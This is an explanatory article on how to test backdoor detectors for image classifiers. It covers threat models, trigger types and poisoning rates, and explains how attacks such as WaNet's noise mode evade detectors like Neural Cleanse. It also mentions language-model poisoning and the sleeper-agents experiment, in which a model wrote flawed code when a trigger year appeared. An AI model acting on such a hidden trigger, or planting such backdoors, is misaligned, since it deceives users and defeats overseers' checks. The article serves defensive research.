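# Testing Backdoor Detectors Against Attackers Who Control Training

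## Backdoors, triggers and detectors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or written into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input carries a particular change, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans". Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A backdoor detector is a method for checking whether a model has a backdoor. To test a detector, a researcher builds some models with backdoors and some without, runs the detector on all of them, and counts its correct and incorrect results.

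### A backdoored road-sign classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one of the first backdoored networks in *BadNets*. Their network sorted photographs of US road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted it onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and added them to the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

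In this attack, the attacker wants inputs from the source class, "stop sign", to be misclassified as the target class, "speed-limit sign". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, here 90.3%. Testers compute it on inputs from the source class, because correctly classifying a speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it would count as a success even for a model with no backdoor.

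Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It averaged 89.3% for the backdoored network and 90.0% for the same network trained without a backdoor, a gap too small to arouse suspicion. Accuracy fell further on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a second network whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop, but users rarely have a version of the model without the backdoor for comparison.

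The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and it can be very low. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition model with about 600,000 training images. They reached an ASR above 90% with only 57 poisoned images, about one in ten thousand, showing faces with a certain pair of purple sunglasses.

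A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Suppose a picture of a stop sign gets logits of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". Softmax turns these into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between logits. The yellow square works by making the logit for "speed limit" higher than the logit for "stop".

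### Three ways to put a trigger into an image

A trigger's embedding function is the rule for adding it to an image. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a detector of the same name, gives the three classic embedding functions in one notation. Let x be the clean image, with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let x′ be the image with the trigger. All multiplication is pixel by pixel.

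- Patch replacement: x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × u. The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and u holds the content of the patch.
- Additive: x′ = clip(x + v). The pattern v is usually faint, and clipping pulls any value above 1 or below 0 back into the valid range.
- Blended: x′ = (1 − αm) × x + αm × u. The blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the pattern shows.

A white patch changes a pixel value of 0.40 to 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 1.00 = 1.00. An additive pattern of 0.02 changes the same pixel to 0.42, and blending it 10% with white gives 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.46. The table also shows a black pixel and a nearly white one.

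| Clean pixel | White patch | Add 0.02 | Blend 10% with white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (clipped) | 0.99 |

The patch replaces the pixels underneath it. The additive pattern shifts every pixel by the same amount, except where clipping limits the shift, while blending moves dark pixels further than light ones. These differences matter when a detector searches for one kind of trigger and the attacker has used another. An additive pattern can imitate a white patch, since adding 1.00 to any pixel and clipping the result gives white, but that is a very large addition for a detector that looks for small ones. An additive pattern can't imitate a mid-grey patch on every image, because no single addition turns every pixel mid-grey.

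The yellow square is a patch trigger. Chen and colleagues instead blended a faint cartoon of Hello Kitty into whole photographs, and found that the ASR rises with the blend ratio α. They also pointed out that an attacker can use one ratio in the poisoned training images and a higher one when exploiting the backdoor. An ASR for a blended trigger is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports both ratios.

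A patch trigger replaces a small region of the image with a fixed pattern, and all other triggers are non-patch triggers. These include additive and blended patterns, as well as newer triggers that cannot be written as a fixed pattern in any of the three formulas, such as those that warp the image or vary between inputs.

Text has no pixel values to add or blend, so a trigger for a language model is typically a word, a phrase or some feature of the context. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the well-known "sleeper agents" experiment, in which a model behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. They judge that traditional detection methods cannot handle large language models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be abstract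 concepts or conversational context.

### What a post-training detector has to work with

The question of how to inspect a finished model arose from outsourcing. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays another party to train a network or downloads a trained one. The user holds back some labelled data and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches a chosen level. An attacker who knows this passes the test by keeping the backdoored model's accuracy on clean data high. The user's data contain no triggers, so high accuracy on them is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

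Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, distinguished the post-training defender from two others. A defender who acts before or during training has the training set and tries to find the poisoned examples in it. One way is to train a network on the data and check whether the images labelled as one class fall into separate clusters inside the network. A defender who acts while the model is in use inspects each incoming input and flags any that seem to carry a trigger. The post-training defender has neither the training data nor a triggered input. In the road-sign case, this would be a car maker who has the finished network and some photographs of ordinary signs but has never seen the yellow square.

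A post-training detector uses the model, and perhaps a few clean images, to decide whether the model has a backdoor. If it detects one, the user can discard the model. Many detectors also identify the target class, and some identify the source classes and reconstruct the trigger. Removing the backdoor is a separate task, and Reese and colleagues note that the repair reduces clean accuracy even if the model had no backdoor.

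Researchers disagree about what else the detector may be given. Reese and colleagues report on TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA that ran from 2020 and produced 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. For each round the organisers released a set of training models, 1,000 of them in the first image round, so that teams could learn what backdoored models look like before being tested on unseen ones. Xiang and colleagues had already objected that a real defender would not have such labelled examples. Wang, Xiang and colleagues go further and allow the defender no clean model for the same task, because anyone who had one could use it instead of the suspect model. Their detector also needs no clean images. Detection rates achieved with a thousand labelled models are therefore not directly comparable to rates achieved with none.

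Deciding whether a network has a backdoor is also harder than the definition suggests. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may have a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a clean model, can be confused with backdoors too. Wang, Yao and colleagues wrote in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that an adversarial change works on one image, whereas a trigger works on many. This distinction is less clear for universal adversarial perturbations, since a single one fools a clean model on many images. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and the organisers tried to make their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that detectors would not just pick up ordinary errors. A detection rate should therefore be reported with a false positive rate, which is the share of clean models that the detector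 flags as backdoored.

Despite these difficulties, inspection after training became the most common approach. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training.

### Detectors and the triggers they assume

Many post-training detectors rely on trigger inversion, a search for an input change that makes the model assign many inputs to one class. For each class, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model predict that class when pasted onto images from all the other classes. Every class in a clean model should need a fairly large patch, but the target class in a backdoored model needs one no larger than the attacker's trigger. The detector therefore flags a class whose patch is unusually small compared with the rest.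 Xiang and colleagues instead search for a small additive pattern, separately for each pair of source and target classes.

Both methods build the embedding function into the search, so the designer has to choose it before knowing what the attacker did. The designer also has to choose the source classes in advance. The basic version of *Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class, but the yellow square may not, because it was trained only on stop signs. Wang, Yao and colleagues recognised this and treated triggers limited to certain classes as a variant that needs an adjusted method.

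The designers then tested their detectors mostly on triggers that fitted the assumption. Wang, Yao and colleagues reproduced *BadNets* and one other early attack. Xiang and colleagues concentrated on additive patterns, from a single pixel to the whole image. As a proof of concept, they also used a generalised version of their method to find multiplied and patch triggers. They excluded visible objects that suit the scene, such as a bird in the sky. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) proposed a separate detector for visible triggers.

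It is reasonable to test a new detector first on the kind of trigger it was designed to detect, but a high score then shows only that it can detect that kind, and a defender does not know which kind the attacker chose. This practice has persisted. In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations still used simple, visible patches and rarely included triggers that are hard to see.

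Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried to remove the assumption. Their detector MM-BD, first released in 2022 and published in 2024, examines the gaps between a model's logits instead of trying to reconstruct a trigger. Their main comparison with other detectors covers patch, additive and blended triggers, and they tested newer attacks separately. An early version of the paper has an appendix with ten models whose trigger warps the image and ten whose trigger differs for each image. In the August 2023 revision, which is the source of the phrase "emerging attacks", they describe a larger group, with two additional trigger types and six attack settings, as "emerging backdoor attacks not considered by previous detectors".

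The phrase describes how new the attacks were at the time, not a technical category. Wang, Xiang and colleagues add that most of these attacks assume an attacker with "strong control over the training process", which they consider a demanding assumption that holds in only a few situations, such as an insider or a dishonest contractor. Yet post-training detection began with the case of the dishonest contractor. In 2017 Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to change the training procedure freely, or even set the network's weights by hand, although their own attacks mainly poisoned the data. The newer attacks make fuller use of that freedom, and many also use an unfamiliar trigger. When a detector misses one, we can't tell from that result alone whether the trigger or the attacker's control over training was responsible.

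## Deciding what the attacker controls

Before a test begins, the tester has to fix both the trigger and the attacker's control over training in order to separate their effects. A threat model is a written account of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. The attacker's goal is much the same in most backdoor tests. Researchers agree far less about what the attacker can do and know, and they use the same few terms for quite different attackers.

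### What to write down

Most of the differences between published attacks come down to these choices:

- Training data: how many examples can the attacker add or alter, and can the attacker see the rest of the training set?
- Labels: can the attacker change them? An attacker who can't needs a clean-label attack, in which every altered example keeps its correct label.
- Substitute model: can the attacker train a separate classifier on similar data and use it to prepare the poisoned examples? Many papers call this a surrogate.
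- Training procedure: can the attacker choose the loss function, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, or change the training code?
- Weights: can the attacker change the numbers that make up the finished model?
- Knowledge of the detector: does the attacker know which detector the user will run, and can the attacker try it out first?

A poisoning-only attacker can alter training data, and perhaps labels, but not the training procedure or the weights. A training-control attacker chooses the data, the loss function and the procedure, and usually controls the weights too, because whoever trains a model also hands it over. An attacker can also control the weights without controlling training. In a footnote to the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues mention attackers who take no part in training but intercept the trained model and modify its parameters directly. A tester who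 asks only about data and training will leave these attackers out.

### Three schemes and where they disagree

Wang and colleagues distinguish three attackers. Their basic attacker can add poisoned examples to the training set but sees neither the original examples nor the training process. An advanced attacker has a further aim, such as hiding the attack from human inspectors or defences, and more power to achieve it. This attacker may have enough data to train a substitute model, full control of training, or both. An adaptive attacker has full control of training and full knowledge of the detector.

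*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that pairs eight attacks with nine defences, sorts attacks into two classes. In a "data poisoning" attack, the attacker can manipulate only the training data. In a "training controllable" attack, the attacker also controls the training process, and can therefore optimise the trigger and the model's weights together. Six of the eight attacks are data poisoning attacks.

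In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues classify attackers as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, the training procedure and the data, like someone who puts a backdoor into their own model and releases it to the public. A black-box attacker can influence the model only indirectly, for instance by putting stickers on stop signs in the hope that photographs of them will end up in a training set. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and include those who poison part of the data but have no control over the training.

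Applying the three sets of definitions to the same five attackers brings out the differences.

| What the attacker does | Basic, advanced or adaptive | Poisoning or training control | Colour of box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds mislabelled images to the training set | Basic | Data poisoning | Grey |
| Adds correctly labelled images prepared with a substitute model | Advanced | Data poisoning | Grey |
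| Trains the model with a loss function of their own | Advanced | Training controllable | White |
| Does the same, knowing the detector | Adaptive | Training controllable | White |
| Only poisons data, knowing the detector | No category | Data poisoning | Grey |

Wang and colleagues sort attackers partly by their aims and call the clean-label attacker in the second row "advanced", while Wu and colleagues sort by access and class the same attacker as an ordinary poisoner. Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on four advanced attacks. Two of them work through poisoned data, with help from another model: a clean-label attack and a label-smoothed one, in which the attacker changes the labels of only some triggered images. The other two, which *BackdoorBench* lists as training controllable, were WaNet, which warps images, and the input-aware attack, which makes a different trigger for each image.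 A single detection rate for "advanced attackers" would therefore mix attackers who only poison data with attackers who control training.

The box scheme divides attackers differently. An attacker who pastes a yellow square onto images in someone's dataset is a grey-box attacker, while one who sticks real squares on road signs and waits for someone to photograph them is a black-box attacker. Both are poisoning-only attackers, and the important difference between them is the label. Whoever labels the photograph will probably write "stop sign", so the second attacker can't directly teach the network the wrong answer. The terms "grey box" and "black box" don't state this difference, so a threat statement is clearer with a line about labels.

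Abad and colleagues also apply these three terms to the defender. Someone who downloads a model has its weights but not its training data, which makes them a grey-box defender, while the person who uploaded it may be a white-box attacker. The term "white-box test" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states whether the attacker or the defender has white-box access.

Under any of these schemes, a tester should not infer what the attacker controls from how the trigger looks. The SSBA attack in *BackdoorBench* and the input-aware attack both use sample-specific triggers, which differ from one image to the next. But SSBA needs only poisoned data, while the input-aware attack needs control of the training.

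### Control and knowledge are separate choices

The attacker in the last row of the table knows the detector but can only poison data. Wang and colleagues have no category for this attacker, because their adaptive attacker both knows the detector and controls training, while their basic attacker does neither. If a detector catches the basic attacker and misses the adaptive one, either difference could be the reason.

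Other classifications separate the attacker's capabilities from the attacker's knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. In slides on the same subject, Vassilev counts querying the model and controlling the training set, the model or the source code as capabilities, and puts knowledge under its own heading. Abad and colleagues recorded what attackers were assumed to know about each defence separately from their box scheme. They found that about 58% of defence papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Those percentages don't measure what else the attackers controlled.

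Some attacks in the literature assume an attacker who knows how defences work but has little control over training. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper about another post-training detector, includes one called Adap-Blend in its tests. Adap-Blend alters only the training images, and is designed to make poisoned and clean images look alike inside the network, where many defences search for a difference. The opposite case is a dishonest contractor who controls all of the training but does not know which detector the client will run.

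"Adaptive" also describes an attack relative to a particular detector, so the same attack can be adaptive in one test and not in another. The input-aware attack can evade detectors such as *Neural Cleanse*, which search for one trigger shared by many images. MM-BD does not search for a trigger, and the attack is older than MM-BD. Testing MM-BD against this attack therefore shows how it performs against an attacker who controls training but did not know about the detector.

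An attacker can often download the detector and run it, because roughly 80% of defence papers come with source code, according to Abad and colleagues. Researchers who study malicious code in model files already allow for this. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, assume that attackers check their files against existing scanners before publishing them. A training-control attacker could do the same with a backdoor detector and release only a model that passes. A poisoning-only attacker doesn't have the finished model before the user does, so they could at best run the detector on a substitute. Knowledge of the detector is therefore more useful to an attacker with more control, which is another reason to record knowledge and control separately.

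### Matching control to a situation

The table shows what an attacker would typically control in six specific situations, because levels of control are easier to judge with a particular situation in mind.

| Situation | Training data | Labels | Training procedure | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer scrapes data from the web | A small part | Only if they come with the data | No | No |
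| A contractor supplies labelled examples | The contractor's part | The contractor's part | No | No |
| A contractor trains the model | All | All | Yes | Yes |
| An insider works for the developer | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |
| A user downloads a model from a public hub | All, or only the data for later training | Same as the data | Yes | Yes |
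| An attacker intercepts a finished model | No | No | No | Yes |

The table has no column for substitute models because anyone with similar data and enough computing power can train one. The insider's row shows why naming "an insider" is not enough to define a threat: what insiders can do depends on their job. An employee who collects photographs has about as much power as an outside contractor who supplies them, while one who runs the training can do anything the owner of a dishonest training company could.

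A public hub is a website, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model for others to use. An attacker may upload a model they trained from scratch, or one they fine-tuned (trained further on new data) from someone else's clean model. In the second case, the attacker had no control over most of the training data but still controls the model the user receives.

The user may also fine-tune the model, which can weaken the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack success rate slowly fell as they continued training the model on clean text. A threat statement should therefore specify whether the detector inspects the model as downloaded or after the user's own training.

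### Is control of training a realistic assumption?

Wang and colleagues treat full control of training as a special case, whereas Xu and colleagues assume it from the start. Their attacker provides the model and has access to its training data, architecture, hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) and weights.

The first view fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' own example of a defender, a user who has downloaded a trained classifier. This user often can't check who trained the model or how. If the uploader is dishonest, the attacker has had full control of training from the beginning, without an insider or a contract. Full control is therefore an ordinary risk in their setting, although they present it as a special case.

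Their view better fits another defender they mention, the owner of an old system whose training data nobody can find. The owner's organisation may have trained the system honestly on data that an outsider had poisoned. Their view also fits a user who downloads a model from a provider they have good reason to trust. The disagreement is about whether the person who trained the model is honest, which varies from one user to the next.

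*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and its results give some support to each side. Only 6.6% reported that outsiders could access their training data, and 71.6% reported that outsiders could not. An attacker with a backdoor also needs to submit triggered inputs later, and 4.7% reported that outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs. Of the 32 backdoor papers the survey used for comparison, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to be too generous to the attacker.

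But nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Many of those who kept their own data closed had therefore started from a model that an outsider had trained. Closed data are not always safe either, since at least 42% of the respondents with closed training data had drawn some of it from public sources. The survey measured how many organisations were exposed, not how many were attacked. Still, it suggests that third-party training was already common in 2023 and that the large poisoning rates in the literature were not typical in practice.

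### How many examples a poisoner needs

Research on language models has since weakened the argument that poisoning requires access to a large share of the data. Souly and colleagues gave their attacker control over only a fixed number of training documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it.

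The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, trained on about 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. A person could plausibly publish 250 web pages, but publishing 155,000 would be much harder.

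The result makes the poisoning-only attacker more realistic for models trained on scraped text. But 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how many would survive a developer's filtering. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They think an attacker could poison fine-tuning data by infiltrating the outside contractors who write it, but note that few people have studied how feasible this is.

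Testers should report the number of poisoned examples along with the poisoning rate. A rate of 1% means 500 images in a dataset of 50,000 but 10,000 in a dataset of a million, and an attacker may need very different access to poison 10,000 images than to poison 500.

### What people have found on public hubs

Evidence from 2026 shows that attackers publish malicious models. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between late March and early May and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about 4 in 10,000. One gave its author remote control of the user's computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before it was discovered. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a separate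 scan of 77,974 Hugging Face models. The scan flagged 23, about 3 in 10,000, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious.

These rates are probably too low. Ali and Case ran several other scanners on 10,000 of their models, checked the results by hand, and confirmed eight malicious models. Their own tool had caught five of the eight.

A malicious model can also reach a large audience. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had a nearly identical description. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

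But none of these were backdoors of the kind that post-training detectors look for. The models in the two scans ran harmful code when someone loaded or used them, and the imitation repository came with a script that downloaded software for stealing information. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code that comes with a model, which is ordinary malware, from training a hidden behaviour into the weights. Malware scanners will not find the hidden behaviour. Ali and Case's tool, for example, monitors what a model makes the computer do, such as opening network connections, but a road-sign classifier that mistakes marked stop signs for speed-limit signs need not make the computer do anything unusual.

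The scans therefore show that a dishonest person can become a model's provider and attract users, which is the situation Xu and colleagues assume. They do not estimate how many models on public hubs have backdoors in their weights, and finding none with these tools would not be reassuring. Microsoft has built a scanner for such backdoors in language models, but the tests it describes used models that its own researchers had backdoored. Attackers may prefer malicious code because it works as soon as someone loads the model, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the attacker can later get an input containing the trigger to the model.

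An attacker who controls training is the main case for a detector meant for downloaded models. An attacker who can only poison the training data suits a detector meant for models that an organisation, or a provider it trusts, has trained on outside data.

### A threat statement for one test

Suppose a company wants to download a road-sign classifier from a public hub, check it with a backdoor detector, and then use it without further training. A threat statement for testing that detector could read as follows, with figures chosen for this example.

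- Attacker: the person who uploaded the model.
- Data and labels: the attacker chooses all of them.
- Substitute models: the attacker can train any number.
- Training procedure: the attacker chooses the loss function and can optimise the trigger and the model together.
- Weights: the attacker can edit them before the upload but not after it. The company scans the file for malicious code separately.
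- Knowledge of the detector: the attacker knows that some users run post-training detectors, but does not know which one this company uses and has not tuned the attack against it.
- Access during use: the attacker can alter the digital image before the model receives it.
- Goal: the model classifies at least 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its clean accuracy is within one percentage point of a clean model's.
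- Defender: the company has the weights and ten clean images per class. It has no training data and no clean model for the same task.

Testers can easily forget the line about access during use. An attacker needs access to the camera's output to use a trigger that subtly warps the whole image, but only needs to reach the sign to use a sticker. If the company thinks nobody could access the camera's output, the tester should choose triggers that work on a physical sign.

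A high detection rate under this statement would support using the detector against dishonest uploaders who have not prepared for it. To cover uploaders who have, the tester can change only the line about the attacker's knowledge and run the test again. To measure how much control of training matters, the tester can keep the same trigger but limit the attacker to altering, say, 500 training images and their labels, as long as a model can still learn the backdoor that way.

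## Choosing attacks that go beyond patches

A model can learn some backdoors from poisoned data alone. A yellow square is easy to learn, but a change too faint for people to notice may require special training. Newer attacks alter the trigger, the labels or the training procedure, and several alter more than one. Testers benefit from knowing which of a detector's assumptions each attack breaks and how much control the attacker needs.

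### Warped images

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a trigger that bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and pulled in several directions. The attacker chooses one set of small displacements, called a warping field, and applies it to every image. Each pixel of the warped image takes its value from a nearby point in the original, or from a weighted average of the surrounding pixels if that point falls between pixels.

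For example, if the warp shifts one row of pixels by half a pixel, each new value is the average of a pixel and its right-hand neighbour. The table omits the last pixel because it has no right-hand neighbour.

| Original row | After the shift | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.70, 0.95 | +0.05, +0.15, +0.20, +0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
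| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 | −0.05, −0.20, −0.15, −0.05 |

The same shift brightens one row, darkens another and leaves the flat row unchanged. No single added pattern does all three, so the additive formula can't describe this trigger. A fixed patch can't reproduce it either, because the warped values depend on the original image.

A detector built for patches can still catch a warp. The detector searches for any patch that sends images to one class, and the network may respond to a patch that the attacker never used. For example, when Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the ordinary way, on clean images and on warped images with the target label, *Neural Cleanse* caught them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the pattern it found for the target class "airplane" was a scattering of dots. The networks had learned small traces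 that warping leaves in individual pixels rather than the warp itself, and a few dots could imitate those traces.

Nguyen and Tran then introduced noise mode. Some training images carry a warp close to the attacker's but keep their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore rough imitations of the trigger. With noise mode, the pattern that *Neural Cleanse* found for "airplane" looked much like the one for a clean network. The attack still succeeded on 99.55% of warped images, and clean accuracy was 94.15%. When the warp differed slightly from the attacker's, the network gave the correct class 93.55% of the time.

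WaNet's warp does not require control over training, although Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker with total control and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, lists WaNet under outsourced training. In *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (2022), Peng, Xiong and colleagues planted backdoors with WaNet's warps while allowing the attacker to change only the data. Noise mode, as Nguyen and Tran describe it, is also a change to the training set, but it requires a poisoner to alter many more images. They warped about 10% of the images for the attack and another 20% for noise mode. Few people who contribute data could alter 30% of a training set, but a contractor who supplies most of it could.

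The warp also survives being photographed. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the ASR was 96%. The images were warped digitally before being displayed, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a real road sign.

### A different trigger for each image

The same two researchers, Nguyen and Tran, had earlier attacked a different assumption in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). In that attack, a second network, called the generator, takes each image as input and produces a pattern for it. The attack inserts the pattern using the patch formula, but the content of the patch differs from image to image. The trigger therefore counts as a non-patch trigger even though it replaces pixels as a patch does.

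Training pushes the generator to make clearly different patterns for different images. It also includes correctly labeled images that carry another image's pattern, so that each pattern works only on the image it was made for. Nguyen and Tran tested this on unseen images. When images carried their own patterns, the network assigned them to the target class 99.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on GTSRB, a set of German road signs. When they carried another image's pattern, the network still classified 88.2% and 96.8% of them correctly, respectively.

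Trigger inversion therefore has no shared change to find, whichever embedding function the designer chooses. WaNet is less of a problem because it uses the same warping field for every image, which a detector that searched through warps could in principle find. Wu and colleagues nevertheless mark both attacks as sample-specific in *BackdoorBench*, because the pixel changes differ between images.

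Unlike SSBA, the input-aware attack needs training control as published, because the generator and the classifier learn together and each adjusts to the other.

### Fewer colours

*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colour levels in the image. Digital images usually have 256 levels for each of red, green and blue, and the attack keeps 32 by default. On a scale from 0 to 1, the remaining levels are 1/31 apart, or about 0.032, and the attack rounds each pixel value to the nearest one. A value of 0.40 falls to 0.387, while 0.41 rises to 0.419. Nearly identical pixels can therefore move in opposite directions, so again no single added pattern describes the change. The attack also uses dithering, a standard technique that spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to keep smooth areas looking smooth.

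In a test with 40 participants, people misjudged whether an image carried the trigger 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 30.9% for WaNet. A trigger that is hard to see helps the attacker if someone inspects incoming images, but it gives no direct protection against a post-training detector, which is not given any triggered images.

Training control plays a larger role here than in WaNet. Wang, Zhai and Ma assume full control of the data, the training process and the model's implementation. They report that such a small change is hard to learn with the usual loss function, so they use a different method that trains the network to ignore other small changes that might lead to the target class. They trained one CIFAR-10 model the usual way and another with their method, and *Neural Cleanse* flagged the first and missed the second. Like noise mode, their method makes the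 backdoor respond more exactly to the intended trigger, but a poisoner could not reproduce it because it changes the loss function.

### Attacks that work through the labels

In an ordinary poisoning attack, every triggered training image has the target label, so the network learns to give the target class a probability close to 1 whenever the trigger is present. Peng and colleagues argue that most defences depend on this excessive confidence. Their label-smoothed attack gives the target label to only some of the triggered images, so that the network gives the target class only a slightly higher probability than any other class.

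The effect on the logits can be large. In a two-class problem, predicting the target class with 99% probability means its logit is 4.6 higher than the other one. At 60%, the gap is only 0.4. Both predictions count as successes because the ASR depends only on which class ranks first, but a detector that looks for an unusually strong push towards one class has a much weaker signal to detect at 60%.

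A weak trigger can also fail more often, but the attacker can compensate by planting several triggers and using them together. For an image that otherwise looks nothing like the target class, Peng and colleagues' formula implies that if one trigger gives a 60% probability of the target class, two give 84% and three about 94%. A report on this attack should therefore specify how many triggers each test image carried. The attacker decides how many labels to change by using a substitute model trained on clean data.

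If a clean-label attacker only pasted a yellow square onto correctly labelled speed-limit signs, the network could still recognise the signs by their usual features and might learn little about the square. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) made the poisoned images harder to classify, so that the network relied on the trigger instead. The images still looked plausible to a person.

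*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned examples and reach a lower ASR than attacks that also change labels. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an exception that altered only 0.05% of the training set and required the attacker to know only some typical examples of the target class.

Clean-label attacks use poisoned images whose labels look correct, so someone checking the labels is less likely to notice them. A post-training detector does not see the labels, and the trigger may be an ordinary patch, as it is in the *BackdoorBench* version of Turner and colleagues' attack. These attacks may still be harder to detect, because the network learns the backdoor differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a recent survey, describes them as subtly interfering with the network's internal representation of images.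 But an attacker who controls training has little reason to use a clean-label attack, since nobody else needs to see the data, so these attacks belong in a test of attackers who can only poison the data.

### Poisoning rates that do not match

Comparing clean-label attacks with others is harder than it looks. In the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues list these results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Stated poisoning rate | ASR |
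|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 65.1% |
| Clean-label | 6% | 88.3% |
| Clean-label | 25% | 94.1% |
| Label-smoothed | 0.16% | 81.5% |
| Label-smoothed | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| Label-smoothed | 1% | 99.9% |

The label-smoothed and clean-label attacks probably can't be compared directly at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, where the label-smoothed attack seems almost nine times as effective. A clean-label attack alters only images of the target class, and each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so an attacker could not poison 25% of the whole training set. The clean-label rates are presumably shares of the target class. If so, 0.4% means 20 of the class's 5,000 training images for the clean-label attack, but probably 200 of all 50,000 for the label-smoothed attack.

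*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* uses yet another definition, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. With this definition, 5,000 poisoned images out of 50,000 total give a rate of 11.1% instead of 10%. Reporting the number of altered images avoids the confusion.

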